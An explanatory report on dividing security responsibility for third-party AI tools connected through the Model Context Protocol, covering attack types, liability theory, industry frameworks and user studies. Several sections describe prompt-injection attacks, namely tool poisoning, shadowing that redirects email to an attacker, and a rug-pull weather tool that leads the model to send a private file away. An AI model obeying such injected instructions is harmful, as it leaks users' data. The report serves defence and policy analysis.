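# Who Is Responsible for the Security of AI Tools: Users, Tool Developers, Protocol Designers and Model Platforms

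## How an AI assistant uses third-party tools, and who controls each step

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now read mail, query databases and run programs, often through small programs written by outside developers. If one of those small programs is malicious or badly made, private files can leak or money can go to the wrong address. Six parties are involved: the developer who wrote the program, the website that listed it, the designers of the protocol that connected it, the maker of the assistant, the company that serves the model, and the person who clicked "allow". Each can blame another, so judging who should have acted requires knowing how an assistant uses a tool and who could have intervened at each step.

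### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up today's weather on its own. The application around the model adds a list of tools to the text the model reads, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. When a tool fits the task, the model writes a structured request (run the weather tool, location New York) instead of an answer. The application carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. This exchange is called a tool call. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model itself never connects to a data source, because everything passes through the application.

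The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets a common format for these exchanges, so that any application can use any tool. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it, and Anthropic released it as an open standard in November 2024 (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By then, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code had adopted it, and more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active.

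MCP connects four parts. The host application is the program the user works in, such as a chat app or a coding editor. A tool server (officially an "MCP server") is a program that offers tools and may run on the user's machine or a remote one. For each tool server, the host application creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The fourth part is the model, which usually runs on the computers of a model platform, a company that serves models through an API. Many people say "client" when they mean the whole application, as *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes, and this causes some confusion about who is supposed to do what.

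The current specification assigns most of the work to the host application. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. Servers should receive only the information they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The messages between client and server are simple. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client asks a server what tools it has, and the server lists one called "get_weather", with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a single input, a city name or zip code. Later the client calls the tool with the input "New York", and the server returns text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy.

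### The nine steps of a call

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into nine steps. Its example is a cryptocurrency transfer, but a weather query goes through the same steps.

1. Initial configuration. The host application reads its settings, fetches the server's package from a package repository (a public store of software) and starts the server.
2. Capability registration. The server supplies descriptions of its tools.
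3. Task proposal. The user types a request.
4. Prompt assembly. The host application combines the request with the conversation so far and other session context, and submits it all to the model.
5. Tool invocation planning. The model picks a tool from the catalogue and writes the request for it.
6. Tool invocation. The client turns that request into a protocol message and sends it to the server, which checks it and runs the tool.
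7. Third-party API invocation. The server contacts whatever outside service it needs, here a weather website.
8. Results return. The server processes the raw data and passes the result back to the model.
9. Response summary. The model writes an answer for the user.

With a remote server, there is no package to fetch at step 1. The code runs on the developer's side, and the developer can change it without anyone downloading anything. Step 2 can happen more than once. The July 2026 revision of the protocol retired the opening handshake, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Clients may now keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's weather example. A tool's description can therefore be different each time the client requests it.

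The assignments of control in this table follow from the roles in the specification; Song and colleagues do not assign control over the steps. "Can see" means the data reach software the party runs or uses. The maker of a desktop application does not necessarily get a copy of the data that pass through it.

| Step | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch and start the server | Tool developer (code); package repository (delivery); user or deployer (choice of server) | Host application; package repository; the user sees a name and some settings |
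| 2. Register the tools | Tool developer writes the descriptions; host application accepts or rejects them | Host application, in full; the user, often only a summary |
| 3. State the task | User | User; host application |
| 4. Assemble the prompt | Host application | Host application; model platform |
| 5. Plan the call | Model platform, through the model it trained or serves | Model platform; host application |
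| 6. Call the tool | Host application sends or blocks the call; tool server runs it | Host application; tool server; the user, if the host displays the inputs |
| 7. Contact an outside service | Tool server; the outside service decides what to reply | Tool server and outside service only |
| 8. Return the result | Tool server writes it; host application passes it on | Tool server; host application; model platform; the user, if the host displays it |
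| 9. Write the answer | Model platform, through the model; host application displays it | User; host application; model platform |

The host application has the fullest view of the process, but it cannot observe step 7. The user controls little beyond step 3 unless the host stops at step 6 to ask permission. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not mandate any particular form of user interaction, so practice varies. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts and found that 7 ask before an ordinary tool call, while 32 have no approval step in their default setup. The study did not cover commercial closed-source hosts, which may behave differently.

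### Where the attacks enter

The most important attacks here use prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in material that the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. At step 4, the user's request, the tool descriptions and earlier results all arrive as text, and models cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the rest.

In tool poisoning, the injected text is in a tool's description or output. The security company Invariant Labs coined the term, and its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) traces the problem to the model receiving the full description while the user typically gets a simplified one. Some hosts show descriptions on a settings page during setup, but according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), important details become obscured once the tool is running. A poisoned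 description enters at step 2, reaches the model at step 4 and does its harm at step 6, when the call goes out. A poisoned output enters at step 8.

In tool shadowing, which Song and colleagues call a "puppet attack", a malicious tool's description changes how the model uses a trusted tool from another server. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in the coding editor Cursor with a trusted email tool and a bogus tool for adding numbers. The bogus tool's description made the assistant send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack works even if the model never calls the bogus tool. It enters at step 2, passes through step 4, distorts the model's plan at step 5 and takes effect at step 6.

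Shadowing is possible even though the protocol keeps the server programs separate. The official overview from Model Context Protocol describes how the host application merges the tools from all connected servers into one list for the model. In that list, every tool's description can influence how the model uses the other tools. A March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), treats risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". Nobody can therefore certify a combination of tools by checking each one alone.

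In a rug pull, a tool is harmless when the user approves it and becomes malicious afterwards. The change enters at step 1 or 2, reaches the model at step 4 and causes damage at step 6. Song and colleagues consider servers started with the commands "npx" and "uvx" especially exposed, because these commands fetch a fresh copy of the package at every run. The protocol allows tool lists to change, and a server that has announced support for change notices should send them to clients that subscribed. But the notices go to the client, not the user, and a malicious developer has good reason not to send them.

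The last type, malicious external resources, can involve a tool developer who has done nothing wrong. The server's code and descriptions contain nothing malicious, but the website it accesses at step 7 contains injected text. That text comes back at step 8 and enters a new prompt at step 4, where it can lead the model to plan further calls at step 5.

### A weather tool that changes after installation

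Suppose a user finds a weather tool on a registry, a website that lists tool servers, then installs and approves it. The tool gets the weather for a city, which matches its description. For six weeks, the server only forwards each request to the developer's computer, which looks up the forecast.

Then the developer publishes a new version with the same code, but adds an instruction to the description for the model to read a private file on the user's machine and include its contents in the weather request. The host application fetches the new version at step 1 and takes in the new description at step 2. When the user asks about the weekend weather, the model plans two calls at step 5 instead of one, first to a file-reading tool that the host already has, then to the weather tool. At step 6 the file's contents go to the weather server, which forwards them to the developer, as it does with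 everything it receives. The user still gets a correct forecast.

This is a rug pull that uses tool poisoning. A program on the user's machine could open the file itself, as ordinary malware does, but an attack through the tool's description also works from a remote server and leaves the code clean for anyone who inspects it. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious server that presented a harmless instruction at installation, replaced it after the second use, and got the client to expose messages from a trusted WhatsApp server. The NSA also warns of a version without an attacker, in which someone deploys a weather server with no restrictions and later repurposes it to handle sensitive data.

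Quite a few parties could have stopped the weather tool:

- The tool developer could have left the description alone. If an intruder published the new version, the developer could have protected the account better.
- The package repository delivered the new version, and could have required a signature or held back a suspicious release.
- The registry could have checked the tool again after the update, and removed it.
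- The protocol's designers could have required fresh approval whenever a description changes.
- The host's maker could have built it to compare the new description with the approved one. Invariant Labs recommends doing this with a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. The host could also have displayed the full inputs, or blocked the call.
- The developer of the file-reading tool could have confined it to one folder.
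- The model platform could have trained the model to ignore such instructions. Its computers also processed both the poisoned description and the request with the file in it.
- The deployer, if the user was at work, could have allowed only fixed versions of tools, or sent all calls through a gateway, a checkpoint that filters and logs them.
- The user could have refused, provided the host asked and showed enough to raise suspicion.

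The weather website that supplied the forecast is about the only participant that could have done nothing. It received the name of a city.

Unlike the list above, *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tries to rank the defenders against 49 attacks. It divides MCP systems into six layers with different owners: model provider, host, client, server, network and registry. For each attack, it names a primary defence, at the earliest point where someone has both the authority and the visibility to prevent the attack, and a secondary defence to contain the damage if the first fails. In its worked example of a rug pull, the registry and approval stage makes the first decision, but can judge only fixed information such as the tool's description and declared interface. The malicious behaviour appears later, at run time, when only the host can catch it. In the case of the weather tool,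 there was therefore nothing wrong for the earliest check to find. The paper assigns defences by reasoning about who is able to act, and does not measure how well anyone does so. It also has no layer for the user or the deployer.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

Calling the host's maker "responsible" for the weather tool could mean that the maker had a duty to prevent the theft, for instance by comparing descriptions. It could also mean that the maker must now block the tool, help users replace any passwords in the file, and tell the people affected. Or it could mean that the maker has to pay for the loss.

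These responsibilities can fall on different parties. The developer clearly had a duty not to steal the file, but may be anonymous and impossible to sue. The package repository can withdraw the bad version for everyone at once, and it is reasonable to expect it to do so even if it did nothing wrong. An employer may have to compensate customers whose records were in the file, although none of its staff saw the new description.

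Writers on MCP do not always distinguish the three. Gaire and colleagues mean prevention when they complain that many vendors leave the hardening of their systems to integrators or end users. Song and colleagues, under the heading of unclear responsibility, first ask whether registries should act as gatekeepers, which is a question about prevention. Within two paragraphs they are discussing liability for hosting a malicious server, which is a question about payment. Someone could consistently answer yes to one question and no to the other.

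One company can also hold several of these roles. Anthropic wrote the protocol and has since donated it to a foundation, but the protocol's governance model did not change. Anthropic also trains and serves the Claude models, makes the host applications Claude Desktop and Claude Code, and runs a directory that listed over 75 connectors in December 2025. When it launched MCP, it supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. If the weather tool had reached a user through Anthropic's directory and Claude Desktop, Anthropic would have been the registry, host maker and model platform, as well as the protocol's original author. If a user finds the same tool on an independent registry and runs it in an open-source host with another company's model, a separate organisation fills each role, and none of them has the whole record of what happened.

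## Tests for dividing responsibility, and the schemes that apply them

About nine parties could have done something to prevent the weather-tool theft. That is too many to hold responsible for the same thing, and being able to help is a weak ground for a duty. Lawyers and economists use four narrower tests: who controls the step where the harm enters, who knows about the danger, who can prevent it most cheaply, and who gains from the activity. Several industry bodies and one government have published schemes that assign security duties for AI systems, and these tests are useful for judging them.

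### Control, information, cost and gain

The first test is control, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. By this test, the weather website that supplied the forecast isn't responsible. The test does little to divide responsibility among the other parties, because most of them controlled a step that the attack passed through.

Asking who had the relevant information leaves fewer candidates for responsibility, because the host application received both versions of the description in full and the user usually saw only a summary. A host could display the changed text, and its maker might then argue that the user was warned. Whether that argument is fair depends on how much effort it takes a person to read and understand such texts.

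Cost is the test that economists have developed furthest. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions rather than try to eliminate accidents, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. This usually means placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important in tort theory (the theory of compensation for wrongs) in fifty years.

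An older rule comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who decided a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is careless under Hand's rule if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. A court that uses this rule has to do the sum itself. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that the court decide only which party was in the better position to do the sum and act on the answer. That suits AI tools rather well. A judge is unlikely to know what it costs to compare tool descriptions or how many attacks the comparison would catch, but a host maker can find out.

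The gain test places the costs of a risky activity on whoever profits from it. One reason is fairness. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives another. Under a negligence rule, a business that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it expands the activity for as long as doing so benefits it, even after the added accident losses exceed the added benefit. By the same logic, a host maker that has good checks but bears none of the remaining losses would connect more tools than it should.

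The dishonest developer of the weather tool fails all four tests, since he could easily have chosen not to steal the file. But a duty does little to deter an anonymous thief, so most of the practical argument is about the next-best party to hold responsible, and the tests can conflict on who that is. For example, an honest developer who publishes a free weather server controls the code and knows it best, but gains almost nothing from it.

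### When several parties must take care

People take less care to avoid a loss that falls on someone else, which economists call moral hazard. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) gives a well-known security example. When American bank customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which they could hardly ever do. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had less fraud and spent less on security. If clicking "allow" moves the loss to the user, host makers are in roughly the same position as the British banks.

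Moral hazard also affects users, who might install anything if someone else always paid for the harm. Lawmakers can address this by making the injurer pay unless the victim was careless too, which gives both sides a reason to be careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys this rule and others for accidents that both sides can help prevent.

Whether both sides *should* be careful depends on how their precautions interact. Some precautions are substitutes, meaning that more care by one party makes care by the other less useful. If they are perfect substitutes, only the party with the cheaper precaution should act. Calabresi's phrase fits this situation best. Other precautions are complements. For example, a developer can offer a file-reading tool that stays inside one folder, but it protects nobody until a user or deployer selects the folder.

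Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) considers three cases, in which security depends on everyone's combined effort, the best effort anyone makes, or the weakest effort. With combined effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. With the weakest effort, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of security for everyone. Tool shadowing looks like the weakest-effort case, because one poisoned description can corrupt the use of every trusted tool in the session, however careful the developers of those tools are. A host that blocks the poisoned description turns the problem into a best-effort one, where a single competent party protects the rest. The risk then is that each party waits for another to provide the protection.

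Ethicists worry instead about the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued for judging people individually by what they contributed and what they knew, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), using the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She also objected that software producers claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

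The economic and ethical approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same facts. Under Calabresi's test, a registry might have no duty if the host could provide the safeguard for less. Thompson would still ask what the registry's staff knew when they left the weather tool online. The economic tests are more helpful for deciding who should build a safeguard, but they are a poor guide to who deserves blame.

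### An illustrative calculation

The following example is illustrative. Its figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for any real tool.

Suppose that 100,000 users each face an expected loss of €50 from malicious tools, or €5 million in all. Every user could inspect each tool, which would cost €60 per user and stop 30% of the losses. The host maker could build a check that costs €100,000 and stops 80%. A registry could run a check that costs €200,000 and stops 60% of whatever losses remain.

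| Precaution, in the order added | Cost | Loss prevented | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €0 | €5,000,000 |
| Host check | €100,000 | €4,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Registry check | €200,000 | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| Inspection by every user | €6,000,000 | €120,000 | €280,000 |

The host check is clearly worth its cost. The registry check is still worth adding after it, because it costs €200,000 and saves €600,000. The two checks are only partial substitutes, so the cheapest cost avoider should not be the only one to act here. Inspection by every user is never worth its cost. Even with no other precaution in place, it would cost €6 million to save €1.5 million, and a perfect inspection would still cost each user €60 to avoid a €50 loss. Under Hand's formula, a host maker would be careless to skip its check, but a user would not be careless to skip the inspection.

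This result arises mainly because the host maker and the registry each pay once, while each of the 100,000 users pays separately. The calculation changes for a small host, because the host check prevents €40 of loss per user and needs 2,500 users to cover its cost. The registry check comes after the host check and prevents only €6 of loss per user, so it needs about 33,000 users.

The registry check is also worth its cost only if it catches attacks that the host misses. To break even, it must stop 20% of the losses that remain after the host's check, and it may fall short if both checks look for the same suspicious phrases. But the registry check is more valuable when the host's check is poor. If the host stopped only 30% of losses, the registry check would save €2.1 million.

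The calculation leaves out false alarms. The host check has a net benefit of €39 per user, so it would still be worthwhile with a few false alarms. The registry check has a net benefit of only €4 per user, which a few wrongly blocked tools could cancel out. The example also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the checks, which they would.

The average loss is €50, but losses vary widely between users. Inspection would be worthwhile for someone with an expected loss above €200 if there were no other protection. With both checks in place, that threshold rises to €2,500. Employers are in a better position because they can inspect a tool once for all their staff. For an employer with 1,000 staff and both checks in place, an inspection that stops 30% of the remaining losses would be worth up to €1,200 and cost €60. It is therefore consistent to say that deployers should inspect tools but users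 should not have to.

Finally, one party pays for a check and another benefits. The host maker spends €100,000 and the users save €4 million. A host maker that considers only its own costs will build the check if it bears more than 2.5% of the losses the check prevents, and damage to its reputation might well cost it that much. The registry would have to bear a third of the losses its own check prevents. A free website that lists tools bears far less than that, so moral hazard is a more serious problem for registries than for host makers, at least with these figures.

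### The cloud model and where it strains

Cloud computing companies faced a similar question when businesses began moving their data onto rented computers. Their answer was the shared responsibility model. As Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* explains, the provider secures the cloud itself, meaning the buildings, hardware and virtualisation software, and the customer secures what it puts in the cloud, such as data, user accounts and settings. The line moves with the type of service:

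- With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents bare computing capacity and has to secure most of what runs on it.
- With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the environment in which the customer builds applications.
- With software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the finished application, and the customer mainly looks after its data, its accounts and how people use the product.

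The article's author works for a security company and wants the same model for AI. Over six to eight months, the company's researchers reported flaws in several AI tools, and vendors almost always replied that the flaws were out of scope. The vendors accepted responsibility for the AI model itself but not for prompt injection, browser weaknesses or user error. This account comes from one company with an interest in the subject, but the pattern is what one would expect from moral hazard. For tools and plugins, the author wants vendors to enforce sandboxing (confining a program so that it can reach little else) and permissions, and customers to vet the extensions.

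Sharing responsibility works in the cloud because the two parties have a contract and a fixed technical boundary between them. A customer's weak password does not change the provider's virtualisation software. An AI assistant has no such boundary, because a tool developer's text can change what the model does, even though the developer does not control the model and often has no contract with anyone. In the weather example, the host, the model and the file-reading tool all worked as designed.

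SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, contrasts dividing responsibility by infrastructure layer with distributing authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, likewise attributes the problem to a responsibility model that recognizes only a provider and a customer, when one application may combine several vendors' models and platforms. Unclear boundaries also tempt developers to leave security to others. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) observe in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that AI developers often delegate security to the language model through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. They recommend giving developers ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes, that don't require expertise in prompt injection.

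### CoSAI's framework

The most detailed attempt to extend the cloud model is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which the coalition's governing board approved on 26 May 2026. Its main principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM were among the contributors, so some of the companies that have duties under the framework also helped write it.

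The framework divides an AI system into five layers. For each layer, it names the parties that must produce evidence of good practice.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, regulation, staff training | End user or organisation |
| AI Information | Data, data classification, access to data | End user or organisation; model provider |
| AI Application | The application, its plugins and its safety systems | Application developer; agentic provider |
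| AI Platform | Model serving, computing infrastructure | Cloud or platform provider; model provider |
| AI Model Provider | Training data, model development, known weaknesses | Model provider |

Eight roles, or "personas", span these layers: agentic platform and framework providers, application developers, data providers, AI system users, AI system governance, model providers, AI model serving, and AI platform providers. An agentic provider supplies the software in which a model plans and calls tools. Governance means the risk officers, compliance teams and boards that set an organisation's rules.

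CoSAI then adjusts the division for four operating models. AI-SaaS covers finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude, AI-PaaS covers services such as AWS Bedrock on which customers build their own applications, and Agent-PaaS covers platforms for building agents. With IaaS, customers run everything above the rented infrastructure. For example, responsibility for the prompts that tell a model how to call tools belongs to the application developer in a finished product, to the agentic provider on a platform, and to the customer on rented infrastructure.

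For third-party tools, the most important row is "AI Plugins & Data Connections". It makes the application developer accountable, which means answering for the result, and the end user or organisation "responsible", which in this kind of chart normally means doing the work. The other parties provide support. The role descriptions, however, give agentic providers primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution and application developers only a supporting role. This difference doesn't matter when one company plays both roles, but when an application maker builds on another company's agent platform, each can cite a passage that favours it.

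In the weather example, suppose that the user had a product like ChatGPT or Claude at home. CoSAI would hold these parties to account:

- The host maker, as application developer, for admitting the tool, for the safety systems that failed to notice the new description, and for the security of the connection.
- The model provider, for the model's susceptibility to the injected instruction and for documenting that weakness. In many cases it is the same company as the host maker.
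- At work, the employer as well, for its access rules and for deciding which data the assistant could reach. A private file open to every tool would count against it.

The framework's own example has a similar result. When prompt injection exposes personal data through a customer-service chatbot, four parties are accountable, each for a different failure. This is consistent with one accountable party per component and helps direct repairs, but it is less useful to a victim who wants to know whom to approach first.

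CoSAI grades agents by autonomy, from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across different domains with human review only afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or organisation has primary accountability for everything the agent does, because a human starts or approves each operation. At L2 and L3, where people approve plans or supervise, accountability moves to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer and the agentic provider share it, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that exactly one party is accountable.

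The lower levels give host makers an incentive to shift responsibility to users. A host maker could ask for permission at every call, claim that its product belongs at L1, and leave the user accountable for the stolen file. The framework guards against this by requiring developers at these levels to make sure that the interface supports informed decisions. A box that reads "allow weather tool?" would hardly meet that standard if the user couldn't see the tool's changed description. The next section covers how much people notice in such boxes.

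The evidence requirements also rise with autonomy. L4 and L5 agents need full action logs and kill-switch tests every month or after each deployment. All agentic applications should record tool calls with their inputs, which in the weather example would have preserved the request containing the file. But CoSAI leaves penalties and liability to law and contracts.

### Agent 3SRM and the AI Controls Matrix

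The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that writes security guidance for cloud customers and providers, publishes the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). The matrix is a spreadsheet of security objectives, called controls, that lists who owns each one, among other things. It originally had 243 controls in 18 domains, and version 1.1 has 247 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). One domain, with 13 controls, covers the security of the models. Organisations can use a companion questionnaire to assess themselves or a supplier.

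The matrix distributes its objectives among five roles:

- The cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure.
- The model provider develops, trains and distributes models.
- The orchestrated service provider runs the platforms that integrate and govern models inside businesses.
- The application provider builds the applications that people use.
- The AI customer uses these services and sets controls within its own organisation.

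These roles describe an ordinary supply chain, in which each company sells something to the next. Agents are harder to fit in because they act on their own, pass work to other agents and use tools that belong to outside organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that this creates problems of attribution beyond the matrix's scope. To address them, it released the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) on 22 June. The model maps the matrix's ownership assignments onto ten layers of an agent system. The alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) divides these layers into three groups: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (4 to 7); and governance and accountability (8 to 10).

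Agent 3SRM also adds a party, the Agent Owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. It defines a chain of accountability for cases where an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent.

In the weather example, the host maker would be the application provider and the company behind the model would be the model provider. If the user was at work, the employer would be the AI customer and, on the most natural reading, the Agent Owner. The employer would be responsible for the assistant reading the file and sending it to the weather server, because both were actions of the agent. This would hold even if the host maker had built a poor check or an employee had clicked "allow". If the user was at home, it is less clear who the Agent Owner would be. Treating the user as the owner would give final responsibility to the person with the least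 information, while treating the host maker as the owner would make Agent 3SRM's result similar to CoSAI's.

A single owner directly solves the problem of many hands, because it is always clear who is responsible. It does less well on the cost test. In the invented example, the host maker could prevent €4 million of losses for €100,000, and no individual employer could match that. An owner that bears all the losses can press its suppliers for better checks, but only if it is large enough to influence them. A ten-person company is not going to change how a major chat application handles tool descriptions. Making the owner responsible for everything could weaken suppliers' incentives unless they also bear some of the cost.

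### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, is voluntary and sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. In the consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's proposal, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures don't measure whether the code prevents attacks.

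The code assigns most of its requirements to Developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system, and System Operators, the organisations that put one to use. Data Custodians control data permissions and integrity. The code also names End-users and Affected Entities. The government created the End-user group mainly to identify the people the other groups should inform and protect, and End-users themselves have almost no duties except to help protect sensitive data from unauthorised access.

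Several provisions apply to third-party tools. A Developer or System Operator that uses an external component must assess its security risks, including those specific to AI. Both must limit the system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. If a System Operator adopts a component that is poorly documented or secured, it must justify the choice in writing and share that justification with End-users. Developers must report threats they can't resolve to System Operators, who must pass the information on. System Operators must log system and user actions, and should analyse the logs for anomalies.

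For the weather tool, the permissions rule would have been the most useful, because a weather request doesn't need a private file. Risk assessment at installation would have helped less, because in a rug pull the tool changes after it is installed. The code recommends new testing after major updates to an AI system, but people may not consider a new sentence in a tool's description a major update.

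The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries took part in the approval procedure. The standard is dated December 2025, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. It keeps the 13 principles and nearly all the wording. ETSI extends the System Operator's role to cover ongoing maintenance, and notes that Developers can be "providers", and System Operators "deployers", under the EU's AI Act. Those legal categories carry binding duties, which a later section covers.

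### The parties that fall outside

The schemes agree fairly well about host makers, model companies and employers, but not about tool developers, registries and protocol designers, which are specific to tool ecosystems. The published role definitions mostly do not mention these three parties, so their placements in this table are inferences from those definitions.

| Party | CoSAI | AI Controls Matrix and Agent 3SRM | UK code and ETSI |
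|---|---|---|---|
| User | AI system user; accountable at low autonomy | Part of the AI customer, at work | End-user, with few duties |
| Deployer | Accountable for policy, access and data classification | AI customer; probably Agent Owner | System Operator |
| Host maker | Application developer, accountable for plugins | Application provider | Developer |
| Model platform | Model provider and model serving | Model provider | Developer |
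| Tool developer | Data provider is the nearest fit | No obvious fit among the five roles | Developer only if the tool counts as an AI system |
| Registry | Covered if it is a platform's own tool catalogue | No obvious fit among the five roles | Probably out of scope |
| Protocol designers | Framework provider is the nearest fit | No obvious fit among the five roles | No obvious fit |

In CoSAI's scheme, data providers supply, among other things, the data that a model uses while it is running. The developer of a weather server would therefore have duties concerning the quality and origin of the forecast, but none concerning the description that carried the attack. The scheme treats an agent platform that offers a tool catalogue as the catalogue's provider, while the customer selects and configures the tools. It has no role for an independent registry. Protocol designers most closely resemble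 the framework providers, who supply software for tool execution, but a published specification is not software, and none of the listed duties concerns what a protocol should require.

The UK government's code comes closest to addressing registries, but it mostly excludes them, because organisations that offer or sell models and components without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope. The government's separate codes on software and cyber governance are likely to apply to them. In the invented calculation, this exclusion leaves nobody assigned to carry out a check worth €600,000.

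Some security requirements are impractical for unpaid developers. The UK code's definition of a Developer includes individuals as well as companies, but a person who wrote a weather server in an evening is not going to maintain an incident management plan. CoSAI's example evidence for agentic providers includes a SOC 2 Type II report, which is an independent audit of how a company's controls worked over a period of months. If host makers or registries demanded that sort of proof from everyone, they would lose many harmless free tools along with the dangerous ones. Some precautions take almost no money or effort, such as protecting the account that publishes new versions, and the cost test supports asking even volunteers for those.

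## Why user vigilance is not enough

CoSAI's rule that users are responsible for agents with little autonomy is fair only if people can tell a dangerous tool or request from a harmless one. Several research groups and one maker of a coding agent have measured how well people do this, and the results are mostly poor, even for people who work in software.

### A mock registry with four malicious servers

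Song and colleagues built an imitation registry that offered 13 tool servers, each with a description, source code and setup instructions. Four were malicious, one for each attack type introduced earlier. The tool-poisoning server, for example, offered weather information but had a hidden function that stole the user's API keys (secret codes that give programs access to a service). The researchers made all four look legitimate but left subtle signs of malice.

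The 20 participants were mostly technical. They included developers, researchers, students and six people with security roles, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP.

In the first task, participants chose servers for a travel-planning assistant without any warning about malicious ones. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 people (75%) picked at least one malicious server. This is close to what chance would produce, since three servers drawn at random from the 13 would include a malicious one 71% of the time. So there is little sign that the malicious servers especially attracted participants or that anything put them off. The figure also depends on how many servers are malicious. If only 1% were, three random picks would include one about 3% of the time.

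The researchers then told participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. One person found all four, and eight found none. Their scores add up to 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80, or 1.15 per person. Someone who named four servers at random would find 4 × 4/13 = 1.23 on average. If everyone named four, the group did slightly worse than chance, even after a warning. But Song and colleagues don't report how many servers each person named. Someone who named only two at random would find 0.62 on average, so a participant who named two and found one may have done better than chance.

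Participants also varied widely around the average. The six people with security roles found 13 of their possible 24 (54%), while the other 14 found 10 of 56 (18%). Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and one of them found nothing, but it seems that only a minority of people have this skill.

Finally, the researchers identified the malicious servers and asked participants to explain how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four. Of the 12 people who had found at least one malicious server, five could explain tool poisoning and tool shadowing, three the malicious external resource, and only one the rug pull. Most participants had looked for malicious servers by checking source code for file operations, outside communications and deliberately obscure passages. This is sensible for ordinary software, but it doesn't help much when the attack is a sentence in a description or arrives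 in a later version.

With 20 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the 75% figure runs from about 51% to 91%. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, research institutes and participants' own recommendations, so the sample does not represent the public. Participants also knew the registry was a simulation, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own files. But Song and colleagues expect ordinary users to do worse, because those users rely more on the descriptions.

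Training might improve these scores, but it would help less with three other problems: users cannot see everything the model reads, their approval does not cover later changes, and they stop reading approval requests that appear all day.

### What users cannot see

Bug reports, like tool descriptions, can contain text that models see and users don't. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM found that outsiders could hide instructions in the formatting of a bug report, where a proprietary bug-fixing assistant would read them but a human reviewer would see nothing unusual. The assistant's development team held that users who asked it for help were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary.

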